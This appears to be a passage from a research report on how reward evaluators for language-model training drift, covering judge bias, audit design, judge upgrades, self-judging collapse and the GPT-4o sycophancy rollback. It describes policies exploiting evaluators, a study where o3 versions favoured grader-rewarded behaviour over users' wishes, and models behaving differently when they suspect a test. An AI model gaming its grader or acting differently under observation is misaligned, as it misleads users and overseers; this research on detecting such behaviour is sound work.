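Raters' expectations don't always bias their scores. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, raters scored duplicate video clips of fish, some labeled with false information about how long the fish had been out of the water. The false labels did not bias the scores, even though most of the scores came from raters who expected time in the air to weaken the fish's reflexes. *Field evaluation of observer bias* compared five home observers who knew which families were in treatment with two who didn't, and reported no significant interactions. But two uninformed observers are too few to show that expectations had no effect.

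Much of the scoring in a training run is subjective, so the trial results for subjective outcomes are probably the better guide. A reviewer who knows that a response comes from late in a run may look harder for signs that the policy has learned to exploit the evaluator, so auditors should hide the training step from reviewers.

Observers who work together can also develop shared habits. In Wildman's study, agreement was 0.70 within pairs but 0.62 between pairs. Half of the pairs had learned the code from a trainer and half had taught themselves. The trainer's group recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour, but both groups had an average reliability of 0.66, so the difference in how they applied the code could not be detected from the agreement figures. Wildman quotes a 1973 review by O'Leary and Kent, who considered such differences large enough to distort the results of a treatment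 study.

Alan Kazdin's 1977 review, *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment*, discusses observer drift, reactivity, complex codes and observers' expectations as influences on agreement between observers. Comparing observers only with one another can't reveal drift they share, and the same is true of a language model judge that changes together with the policy. Detecting shared drift requires a fixed outside standard.

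### Long projects with and without drift

Human observers can stay consistent for months. Nicklin, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system*, had their main coder score matches for nine months and re-score one match from each month. The coder's two ratings of how well players performed each action agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.74 to 0.82, with no clear trend. Nicklin and colleagues conclude that drift had no effect.

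However, their design could have missed a slow drift. The coder re-scored each match within a few weeks of first scoring it, so a small change in standards each month would have barely affected any one comparison, even if it added up over nine months. As Nicklin and colleagues acknowledge, re-scoring the first match at the end would have been a better test. The coder was also one of the researchers and knew about the checks.

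In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, Deinzer, Shankar-Subramanian and colleagues (2021) found that the person coding brushing movements from video had drifted. All the video coders had passed a calibration test with an intraclass correlation of at least 0.90. The drift showed up when a second coder, blind to the first coder's results, re-scored ten random videos. Deinzer and colleagues then had another coder recode the brushing movements in all the videos.

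That case shows that a good result in a qualifying test is weak evidence about the quality of later work. It also shows why the check needs a trusted standard. If an observer's new scores differ from the old ones, either set could be better. Deinzer and colleagues used a second calibrated coder as the standard, and an anchor set can serve the same purpose in a training run.

### What a language model evaluator can react to

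A language model evaluator with fixed weights has no memory of earlier calls, so it can react to a check only if something in the current call reveals it. This makes checks much easier to hide than they were for Reid and DeMaster, who had to deceive their observers.

An audit can easily differ from a training call by accident. Another team may write a new grading prompt for the audit, mention that the results will decide whether the run continues, or ask for a longer explanation. The audit then measures how the evaluator behaves with that prompt, which may not be how it behaves in training.

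### Telling judges about the consequences

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether information about a verdict's consequences changes the verdict. Three judges each labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, once with a neutral system prompt and once with each of three additions to it, giving 18,240 judgments. The first addition stated that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, the second that they would be permanently removed from service, and the third that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

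The largest effect on the two safety benchmarks was on subtly harmful responses to HarmBench prompts. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek marked 33.1% of them as unsafe with the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% with the addition about deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected this addition to make judges stricter.

That result is the most extreme of 72, and it comes from the only judge that ran with sampling on. On the other safety benchmark, WildGuard, the same addition made the same judge 2.4 points more likely to mark subtly harmful responses as unsafe. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and the addition. The averages in their appendix's detailed results are smaller, from 0.3 to 2.6 points, with an overall mean of about 1.6.

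All nine of these averages show a shift toward leniency, but they are not independent. For each judge, the three additions are compared with the same neutral run, so if the judge happened to be strict in that run, all three would seem to make it more lenient.

Besides stating a consequence, each addition began with the capitalised words "important context" and a description of the evaluation, such as "a critical safety audit". Gupta and colleagues did not test this opening on its own, so it may account for some of the shift. That would help explain why the promise of deployment and the threat of removal had similar effects.

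Under either explanation, text around a response can change the verdict, so an auditor doesn't need to know which one is right. The size of the change can also differ between responses, in which case group comparison wouldn't cancel it. With the neutral prompt, the DeepSeek reasoning model marked 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses and 9.4% of the good ones as unsafe, which gives a Youden's *J* of 0.24 for telling them apart. With the addition about deployment, the figures were 23.3% and 8.1%, and *J* fell to 0.15.

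### Why the reasoning showed no sign of it

Gupta and colleagues also searched the reasoning model's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning is not enough to detect the bias.

The search used a short list of words and phrases, including "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "my score", so it would have missed a judge that wrote "a harsh verdict could hurt this model". The consequences can also influence a judge that doesn't mention them, so even a perfect search could not rule out an effect on its reasoning.

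The complete absence of matches is suspicious because the list also included "production" and "consequence", words a model would probably use occasionally when assessing thousands of responses to dangerous requests. The software may never have passed the reasoning text to the search. The detailed results for this judge also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. Running a search like this first on examples of reasoning that do mention the consequences would show whether it finds them.

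### Showing judges other opinions

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5 with and without simulated comments attributed to six named people. The six all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong answer, or were evenly split.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the commenters were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Four other judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern either way. An auditor therefore can't use one correction for the effect of comments on every judge. Four of the six judges had only seven to nine billion parameters, so larger evaluators may react less to comments.

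Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate an answer blind, then report whether the discussion changes its rating. Every member of an audit panel should likewise score a response before seeing anyone else's verdict, including the training evaluator's. Otherwise, the members may agree partly because they influenced one another.

Giving judges a correct reference answer had a much bigger effect. Without it, the four small judges scored known correct answers 3.91 on average and known wrong answers 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, more than doubling the gap. If an audit prompt includes a reference answer and the training prompt doesn't, the audit will make the evaluator look far more accurate than it is in training.

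### When the policy reacts

People also behave differently when someone is watching. *Observe Before You Leap* cites a study that found 35% more handwashing when an observer was present than when a motion sensor hidden in a bar of soap recorded it.

A policy may similarly respond to signs that a grader will score its answer. Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), the Apollo Research and OpenAI paper mentioned earlier. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often than earlier ones did.

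The experiment shows how a policy could earn high rewards from an accurate evaluator and still disappoint users. If the policy writes one kind of answer when it expects a grader and another when it expects a user, the evaluator scores only the first kind. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the conflict was artificial and the versions all came from one run.

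During alignment evaluations, some models say they suspect they are being tested. This suspicion may not change how a model behaves, but an obviously artificial prompt is still a poor way to find out what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

An auditor who only wants to check the evaluator can avoid this problem by using rollouts the policy already wrote during training. The policy can't react to a check that happens afterwards, just as people couldn't react to a sensor they didn't know about.

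An auditor can't tell from stored rollouts how the policy responds to real users. To test that, the auditor can write each task in two versions, one in the usual training format and one that looks like an ordinary user message, with no sign of grading. The evaluator then scores the responses to both versions in random order, without seeing which version each response answers.

The auditor should run the same test on the starting policy, because a task's wording can affect quality for reasons unrelated to training. Suppose the training format raises scores by one point out of 100 before training and by six points after 800 steps. The five-point increase suggests that the policy has learned something specific to that format. It may be responding to signs of grading, or it may have had more practice with the format. The auditor would need to vary the cues separately to find out.

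### Making audit calls look like training calls

The simplest way to make an audit call look like a training call is to copy a real training call. The pipeline stores every request to the evaluator in full, including the system prompt, the rubric, the response and the sampling settings. A program later picks some of these requests at random and resends them, changing only the random seed.

The program must not choose requests by their scores. If it picked only requests that had received high scores, some of those scores would have been high by luck, so the second scores would be lower on average. The auditor might then conclude that a stable evaluator had become stricter. Audit requests should also go through the same queue as training requests, because server load can affect a model's output even at a temperature of 0.

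To measure error rates, an auditor also needs responses with known labels, which are harder to disguise. If the policy's answers grow much longer during a run, as they did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, a handwritten two-sentence example will stand out by the end. A better method is to take a recent rollout that meets a criterion, remove or reverse the required fact, and have an expert confirm that it no longer meets the criterion. The edited response still matches the policy's other recent responses in length and style.

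The disguised responses must not affect training. Since they look like rollouts, the pipeline needs a record of which scores to leave out of the update. The evaluator must not be able to see this record, so the prompt should not contain labels such as "test case 14."

The auditor can test whether disguised audit calls can be told apart from training calls by showing another language model some labelled examples of each, then asking it to sort a mixture of 200 audit calls and 200 training calls. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on average, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so 60% accuracy would mean that the two kinds of call differ in some way the model can detect.

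Sometimes an audit needs a different prompt, for example to get an explanation for each verdict. The auditor should then measure its effect by having the evaluator score the same responses with both prompts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 responses, 60 fail with the training prompt but pass with the audit prompt, and 30 do the opposite. Random variation between calls would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the difference of 30 means that the audit prompt raises the pass rate by three points, with a standard error of about one point.

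Smaller effects require larger samples. The average shift in Gupta and colleagues' detailed results was 1.6 points. If the same share of verdicts changed, an auditor would need about 1,400 responses for a shift of that size to be twice its standard error. An overall shift near zero can also result from opposite shifts for good and bad responses that cancel out, so the auditor should measure the two separately wherever trusted labels exist.

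Telling the evaluator to "score carefully, because an expert will check your verdict" might be an easy way to improve it. Gupta and colleagues' results don't show whether this would work, because they only told judges about consequences for the model being judged. If it does work, the sentence should be in every training call. If it were added only to the audit, the audit would measure a more careful evaluator than the one that supplies the rewards, which is also the problem with announced spot checks.

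The findings from the 1970s apply most directly to the people who provide trusted labels. These labelers should not know the training step or the evaluator's verdict, and they should see early and late rollouts in random order. They may still guess which rollouts are from late in training if the policy's answers have become much longer. The auditor can ask them to guess and see how often they are right.

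These reviewers also need hidden checks. A second reviewer can independently label a random share of their work, and some responses from the first week can reappear among new ones months later. The repeated responses would help catch a slow change in standards that monthly comparisons of recent work can miss. Reviewers may recognise a response they have seen before, so it helps to choose unremarkable ones and leave a long gap.

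## Drift when the evaluator itself changes

An evaluator has changed if it would now give the same response a different score. The change is sometimes accidental and sometimes a deliberate part of the training method.

### What can change between the first score and the last

| What changes | How it would show | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Many verdicts on stored responses change after a certain date, while the average may rise, fall or stay put | Run saved weights, or request a dated version from the provider |
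| Serving software | Verdicts flip more often on identical requests, or more outputs become unreadable | Keep the same software, hardware and parser for the whole run |
| Scoring prompt | Scores shift on all criteria at once | Lock the prompt and treat any edit as a new version |
| Rubric text | Scores shift on the edited criterion and sometimes on its neighbours | Retest the whole rubric before using the edit |
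| Examples in the prompt | Scores shift most for responses that resemble the old or new examples | Use one fixed set of examples, at least for all rollouts in a group |
| The evaluator's weights | Scores on stored responses move after each update | Freeze the weights, or save a copy at every update |

People can easily change a scoring prompt without thinking of it as changing the evaluator. To imitate a silent policy change, Li gave the same model a harsher prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. Late in a run, when most rollouts are good but not flawless, a prompt like this could lower them all to the same score and remove the differences that training needs.

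Prompt text that has nothing to do with quality can also affect how much a judge's old and new versions differ. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of two judges a packet of irrelevant facts with each item. This changed the gap between the versions' scores by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, more than relevant facts did.

The parser needs as much care as the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software that checks mathematical answers. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of answers that were all equivalent to the correct one. A routine update that changed a default setting could have a similar effect.

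In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that editing a rubric can shift an evaluator's verdicts on material outside a benchmark without lowering its agreement with that benchmark. They also found that a policy trained on those verdicts learns the shift.

### What judge upgrades change

Developers may be tempted to switch to a newer or larger evaluator during a long run. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested how much such upgrades help by comparing eight evaluators on four datasets with human labels. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax M2.

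Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, and also raised it on a sample of users' votes between chatbots. No other step between neighbouring sizes made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. On the other two datasets, the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest one, though chance could explain this.

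Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 points, but they may have disagreed on many individual items. The significance test compares the number of verdicts an upgrade corrects with the number it makes wrong. If a new release corrected 40 of LLMBar's 419 verdicts and made 40 others wrong, accuracy would stay the same even though 19% of the verdicts had changed. Switching to that release halfway through a run would reverse some of the policy's rewards.

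Upgrades also don't reliably remove biases. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts and the MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest MiniMax release was at the top of that range.

Zhang and Yang studied scores rather than choices between two answers, and scoring is closer to how most evaluators supply rewards. They had old and new versions of three open models score proposals for machine learning research, using saved weights so that nothing else could change. The last column of the table comes from 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, and the other results come from larger pools. The shifts in average score and the figures in the last column are in standard deviations.

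| Upgrade | Average score | Change in the top 30% | Part of that change beyond rerun noise | Gap between sound and flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Upgrading Qwen mostly changed how lenient it was, and comparing rollouts within a group largely cancels that kind of shift. Upgrading Gemma hardly changed the average score but reordered the proposals, so it would change which rollouts training reinforces. The new Gemma seems to be the better judge, since it separates sound from flawed proposals much more clearly, but rewards from before and after the switch would not be directly comparable because they reflect different standards.

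The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If rollouts behaved like these proposals, and independently of one another, about 56% of groups of eight would receive eight identical scores and provide no training signal. The new version's written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading only the comments would not have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the new version's spread of scores and made no difference to the old version. On a separate set of code reviews, the new version still distinguished good from bad.

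An evaluator prompt that works well with one model version needs testing again with the next, on material from the run itself. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls before a switch to check first whether the scores have bunched up, then whether the items' ranking has changed more than it would in a rerun, and finally whether only the average has moved. For a training run, the test items should include several rollouts per prompt, as in any retest.

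A small test set can understate or overstate how much scores shift when the evaluator changes. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test items but by 0.73 on a larger pool. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the test items and 0.11 on the pool. GPT-5.5 and the new Qwen shifted in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that newer evaluators are stricter. The simplest protection is to use the same evaluator for the whole run. This is easiest with saved weights, since even a dated version from a provider doesn't guarantee that the weights stay the same.

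### Reward models retrained during the run

Some developers change the evaluator on purpose, because the policy can learn to exploit a fixed one. *Cooper* (2025) tests this with a small reward model that checks mathematical answers against a reference answer. One run kept the reward model's weights fixed, and another updated them at every training step.

For each update, a rule-based checker picks out a rollout with a correct answer. The checker misses many correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. A language model then rewrites the solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

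Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 54.6% before training. With the fixed reward model, rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 and accuracy collapsed, ending at 29.7%. With the updated reward model, accuracy rose to 58.1%. Using the rule-based checker alone gave 57.6%, so almost all of the benefit of updating the reward model came from avoiding the collapse.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed at about 89.7% throughout the updates, which shows that retraining hadn't damaged it. But the fixed reward model had scored 89.4% on the same benchmark and the policy still exploited it, so benchmark accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the policy could fool the reward model.

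Retraining a reward model doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing, where no rule can pick out a correct answer. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits found during training did not stop the exploitation, and its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Leaving the reward model unchanged and adding a changing list of penalties for those habits worked better, but a habit has to appear in the policy's responses before anyone can add a penalty for it.

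### Policies that judge themselves

In the extreme case, the policy is its own evaluator. A common method, which requires no reference answers, samples several of the policy's answers to a problem, treats the most frequent one as correct and rewards every rollout that gives it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of rewards that matched the correct answers fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward rose.

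Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong. Two of them are "12", and the other six all differ from each other. "12" wins the vote, so the two rollouts that gave it get undeserved credit, and the other six correctly get none.

| Rollouts answering "12" | Average reward | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0% |

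The reward measures only how much the answers agree. If $p$ is the share of rollouts that give the winning answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, then training to the optimum on one fixed vote would change that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the winning answer's share would grow from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. An actual update moves the share in the same direction, but only part of the way. The formula is the same whether the winning answer is right or wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. The model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three of them.

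As long as each problem's winning answer stays the same, the drift is response shift, because a given answer still earns the same reward as at the start. The evaluator changes when a winning answer changes. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how this can happen across a whole dataset. A change that pushes all answers the same way, such as a preference for one value, gains support from every problem, while knowledge about a single problem gains support only from that problem. In the worst case, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem, and a correct answer that used to win the vote earns nothing.

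Training on a dataset of 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more ended in collapse. Self-judging may therefore be safe for brief tuning on a small set of problems, but the runs in this report are very different.

### Frozen and updating self-scorers

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for self-certainty, a measure of its confidence in the words of its own response. One version measured this confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, while the other used the model being trained, so the scorer changed with every update.

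Around step 100, the policy trained with the frozen scorer learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, but its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The policy trained with the updating scorer didn't learn this trick and remained stable for all 150 steps.

That run is too short to justify recommending an updating scorer in general. Gupta and Joshi point out that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere, and the majority vote also changes with the policy but doesn't prevent collapse. Updating a scorer may help it avoid a particular exploit because its weaknesses keep changing, but it gives the scorer no new information about which answers are right.

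Outside information helps more. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a proof checker to confirm the winning answer. Its models did about as well as models trained on the correct answers (35.40 versus 35.56, averaged over nine benchmarks). In another study, correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random.

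A policy can also judge itself usefully when checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this on arithmetic puzzles where given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the policy's true success rate kept rising. Even on these puzzles, the smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts. The results are weak evidence about rubric scoring, because judging whether medical advice is complete and safe is probably not much easier than writing it.

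### Rubrics rewritten as training proceeds

A rubric can become less useful during training even if the evaluator applies it perfectly, because a criterion that every rollout meets no longer affects the advantages. In a toy experiment, *DR Tulu* (2025) used a prompt for a long survey of a research field and a starting rubric that required only a mention of the field's first paper. A policy can meet that requirement with one sentence, after which good and bad surveys get the same score.

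*RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between responses with ones that check for remaining differences in quality. It keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores fixed, so the reward always ranges from 0 to 1. However, the standard for earning a given reward can still change. Suppose a response meets three of four equally weighted criteria and earns 0.75. If *RARE* then replaces one of the three met criteria with a harder one that the response fails, its reward falls to 0.50.

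Within a group, replacing a criterion mostly helps, because the old one no longer separated the rollouts. But the policy is then no longer rewarded for meeting the old criterion. If that criterion required a warning about drug interactions, the policy could drop the warning later in the run without losing reward. The policy therefore needs occasional checks against retired criteria, even if they no longer count towards the reward.

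Adding criteria without removing any avoids this problem. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes an earlier method, OnlineRubrics, that only adds criteria. Average rewards from different points in the run still can't be compared directly, because the same response can score differently as the rubric grows. A response that meets eight of ten criteria scores 0.80, but if the rubric gains five criteria and the response meets only one of them, its score falls to 0.60. The evaluator also has to judge more criteria in every call.

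*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) rewrites its rubrics only when rewards have stayed saturated for a while, and returns to training the policy once the rubrics stop improving. Rewards are therefore comparable over long stretches, unlike in a method that edits the rubric continuously. It trains the rubric-writing model using a frozen judge, so at least one part of the system stays fixed.

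### Keeping up with the policy, or keeping a fixed scale

The case for updating the evaluator rests on how quickly policies exploited fixed ones. Policies exploited frozen self-certainty after about 100 steps and the frozen reward model after about 120, whereas Liu and colleagues' run lasted 1,200 steps. However, these models were small and the scorers were easy to exploit, so a capable rubric judge may resist exploitation for longer.

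The main drawback of updating the evaluator is that nobody can tell from the reward curve whether the policy is improving. The evaluator and the policy can also go wrong together. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and drifting criteria, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to detect than the one it replaced.

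Updating the evaluator worked best when the new information came from something the policy couldn't influence, such as a rule-based checker, a proof checker or correct labels. It helped little when the evaluator learned mainly from the policy's own judgments. Developers without such an outside source have less reason to update the evaluator, and could instead fix the rubric's known gaps before the run starts.

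Teams that update the evaluator during a run can keep rewards comparable by having the old and new versions score the same rollouts at each change. If the average reward drops from 0.70 to 0.58 after an update, and the old version still gives those rollouts 0.70, the drop comes from the evaluator. Errors in these comparisons add up, so if each has an independent standard error of 0.01, the total adjustment after ten updates has a standard error of about 0.03. Re-scoring everything with the first version avoids this buildup, but the policy may have learned to write responses that the first version overrates. Of these checks, only a small set of recent rollouts with trusted human labels avoids both problems.

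### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case of changed rewards involves GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on April 25 made the model noticeably more eager to please. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll back the update three days later.

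OpenAI traced the problem partly to its rewards. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

Adding a reward can have this effect even if every existing evaluator works as before. Suppose the primary evaluator scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.3 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. With the primary evaluator alone, the honest answer leads by 0.4. If the two signals are averaged equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

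This was a deliberate evaluator change between two versions of a product, not gradual drift within one run, and OpenAI's account gives no evidence that any single evaluator became less consistent. The rewards may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update also adjusted the model's default personality.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought OpenAI's updated model seemed slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update after users in comparison tests responded well to it. Those tests relied on users' immediate reactions, as the new reward did, so behaviour that the reward had encouraged was likely to score well in them too.

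## Drift when the evaluator is fixed and the policy changes

In response shift, a fixed evaluator's error rates change because the policy's responses change. Developers usually test an evaluator before training, on responses from the starting policy or from other models, so the results may not hold later in the run.

### Why a frozen evaluator's error rates move

A false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of bad response. Suppose an evaluator accepts 5% of bad responses with obvious mistakes and 60% of those with subtle ones. If 90% of bad responses have obvious mistakes and 10% have subtle ones, its false-positive rate is 10.5%. If the share with subtle mistakes later rises to 70%, the rate becomes 43.5%, although the evaluator would still give each response the same verdict as before.

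The mix of mistakes can change because the policy improves. A more capable policy stops making the mistakes that are easy to spot, so the ones that remain are harder to catch. This would happen even if a perfect evaluator supplied the rewards.

The mix of responses also changes through selection. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. If true quality and evaluator error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring of eight rollouts scores an average of about two points above the mean, and half of that lead is error. The random part of the error mostly cancels over many batches, but the policy learns to produce whatever the evaluator consistently overrates, such as confident wording.

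Researchers can measure the effect of improvement by giving one evaluator responses from weaker and stronger models. To measure the effect of selection, they need to take measurements during a training run, because the models in that comparison were not trained against the evaluator.

### Evidence from fixed sets of responses

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. A Qwen2.5 verifier with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. These are the figures that Gupta and Joshi cite. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, its $J$ on the stronger model's work would be only 0.17.

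The weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained surface errors, such as contradictions. Stronger models tended to make one mistake early and reason consistently from there, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which can hide the problem from an auditor who counts only how many wrong answers were accepted. If a weak model is wrong 80% of the time and the evaluator accepts 32% of its wrong answers, about 26% of all its responses are wrong but accepted. If a strong model is wrong 30% of the time and the evaluator accepts 83% of its wrong answers, the figure is about 25%.

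Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, studied how long a fine-tuned judge stays usable. They trained nine judges, using three models and three training methods, to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The training solutions came from older or smaller models that solved about 25% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate on solutions from stronger models, which solved about 45%, with drops of 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

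Some of that drop may occur because stronger models' solutions are harder for any judge. Training new judges on those solutions shows how much of the drop was due to outdated training data. The new judges were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on the stronger models' solutions, depending on the model and method. With one method, a Llama judge had lost 4.1 points and retraining recovered only 0.3, so outdated data was not its main problem. With another method, the same model had lost 5.5 points and retraining gained 7.0.

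Developers may not need to retrain a judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues trained three of the old judges further on the new solutions, and two came within a point of a fully retrained judge. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions missing from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Fine-tuning a judge on the prompts of the planned run might therefore help as much as training it on newer responses.

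False negatives can increase too. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), rule-based checkers recognised a smaller share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker models. The strong models solved harder problems, and the rules often failed to recognise correct answers to those problems.

These results all compare different models, which also differ in style and training, so they can only suggest what happens as a single policy learns. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs. For checkers that have a reference answer, they describe the claim that errors shift during training as a hypothesis. They also cite a run that doesn't fit the pattern, in which incomplete unit tests gave credit to wrong programs, but the amount of this credit did not grow over 800 steps.

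### Wrong credits during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked rubric judges' errors during training. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) on either medical or science prompts. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. The training judge and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both graded the answers.

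Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, weighted 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three panel members reject the second and third. The rate is then (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. The measure is cautious because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three members reject it.

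| Prompts | Training judge | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The problem persisted with larger policies. With the weak judge on medical prompts, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

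The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes. Suppose that early in a run, 60 of 100 new credits are deserved and 40 are undeserved. Later, the policy has less left to learn, so only 20 new credits are deserved, while 40 are still undeserved. The rate has risen from 40% to 67% (40 of 60).

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. If those scores show no further improvement, the additional reward must come from a change in the judge's errors, with the judge either crediting more unmet criteria or missing fewer met ones.

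Scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench support the same conclusion. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that until the end. This test was independent of the training rubrics, but it still relied on a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers.

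Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the curves would vary between runs. Their check of the panel against human experts used responses from GPT-4 models, not the policy's late responses. The panel is also a fixed evaluator, so its accuracy could have changed during the run.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how close the policy's ordinary answers have come to those it would write if it could see the rubric.

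To compute it, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

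The responses written with the rubric in view are a useful target because they are much better than the policy's ordinary answers. Throughout the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave them average scores of 0.75 to 0.83, at least 0.45 higher than the ordinary answers.

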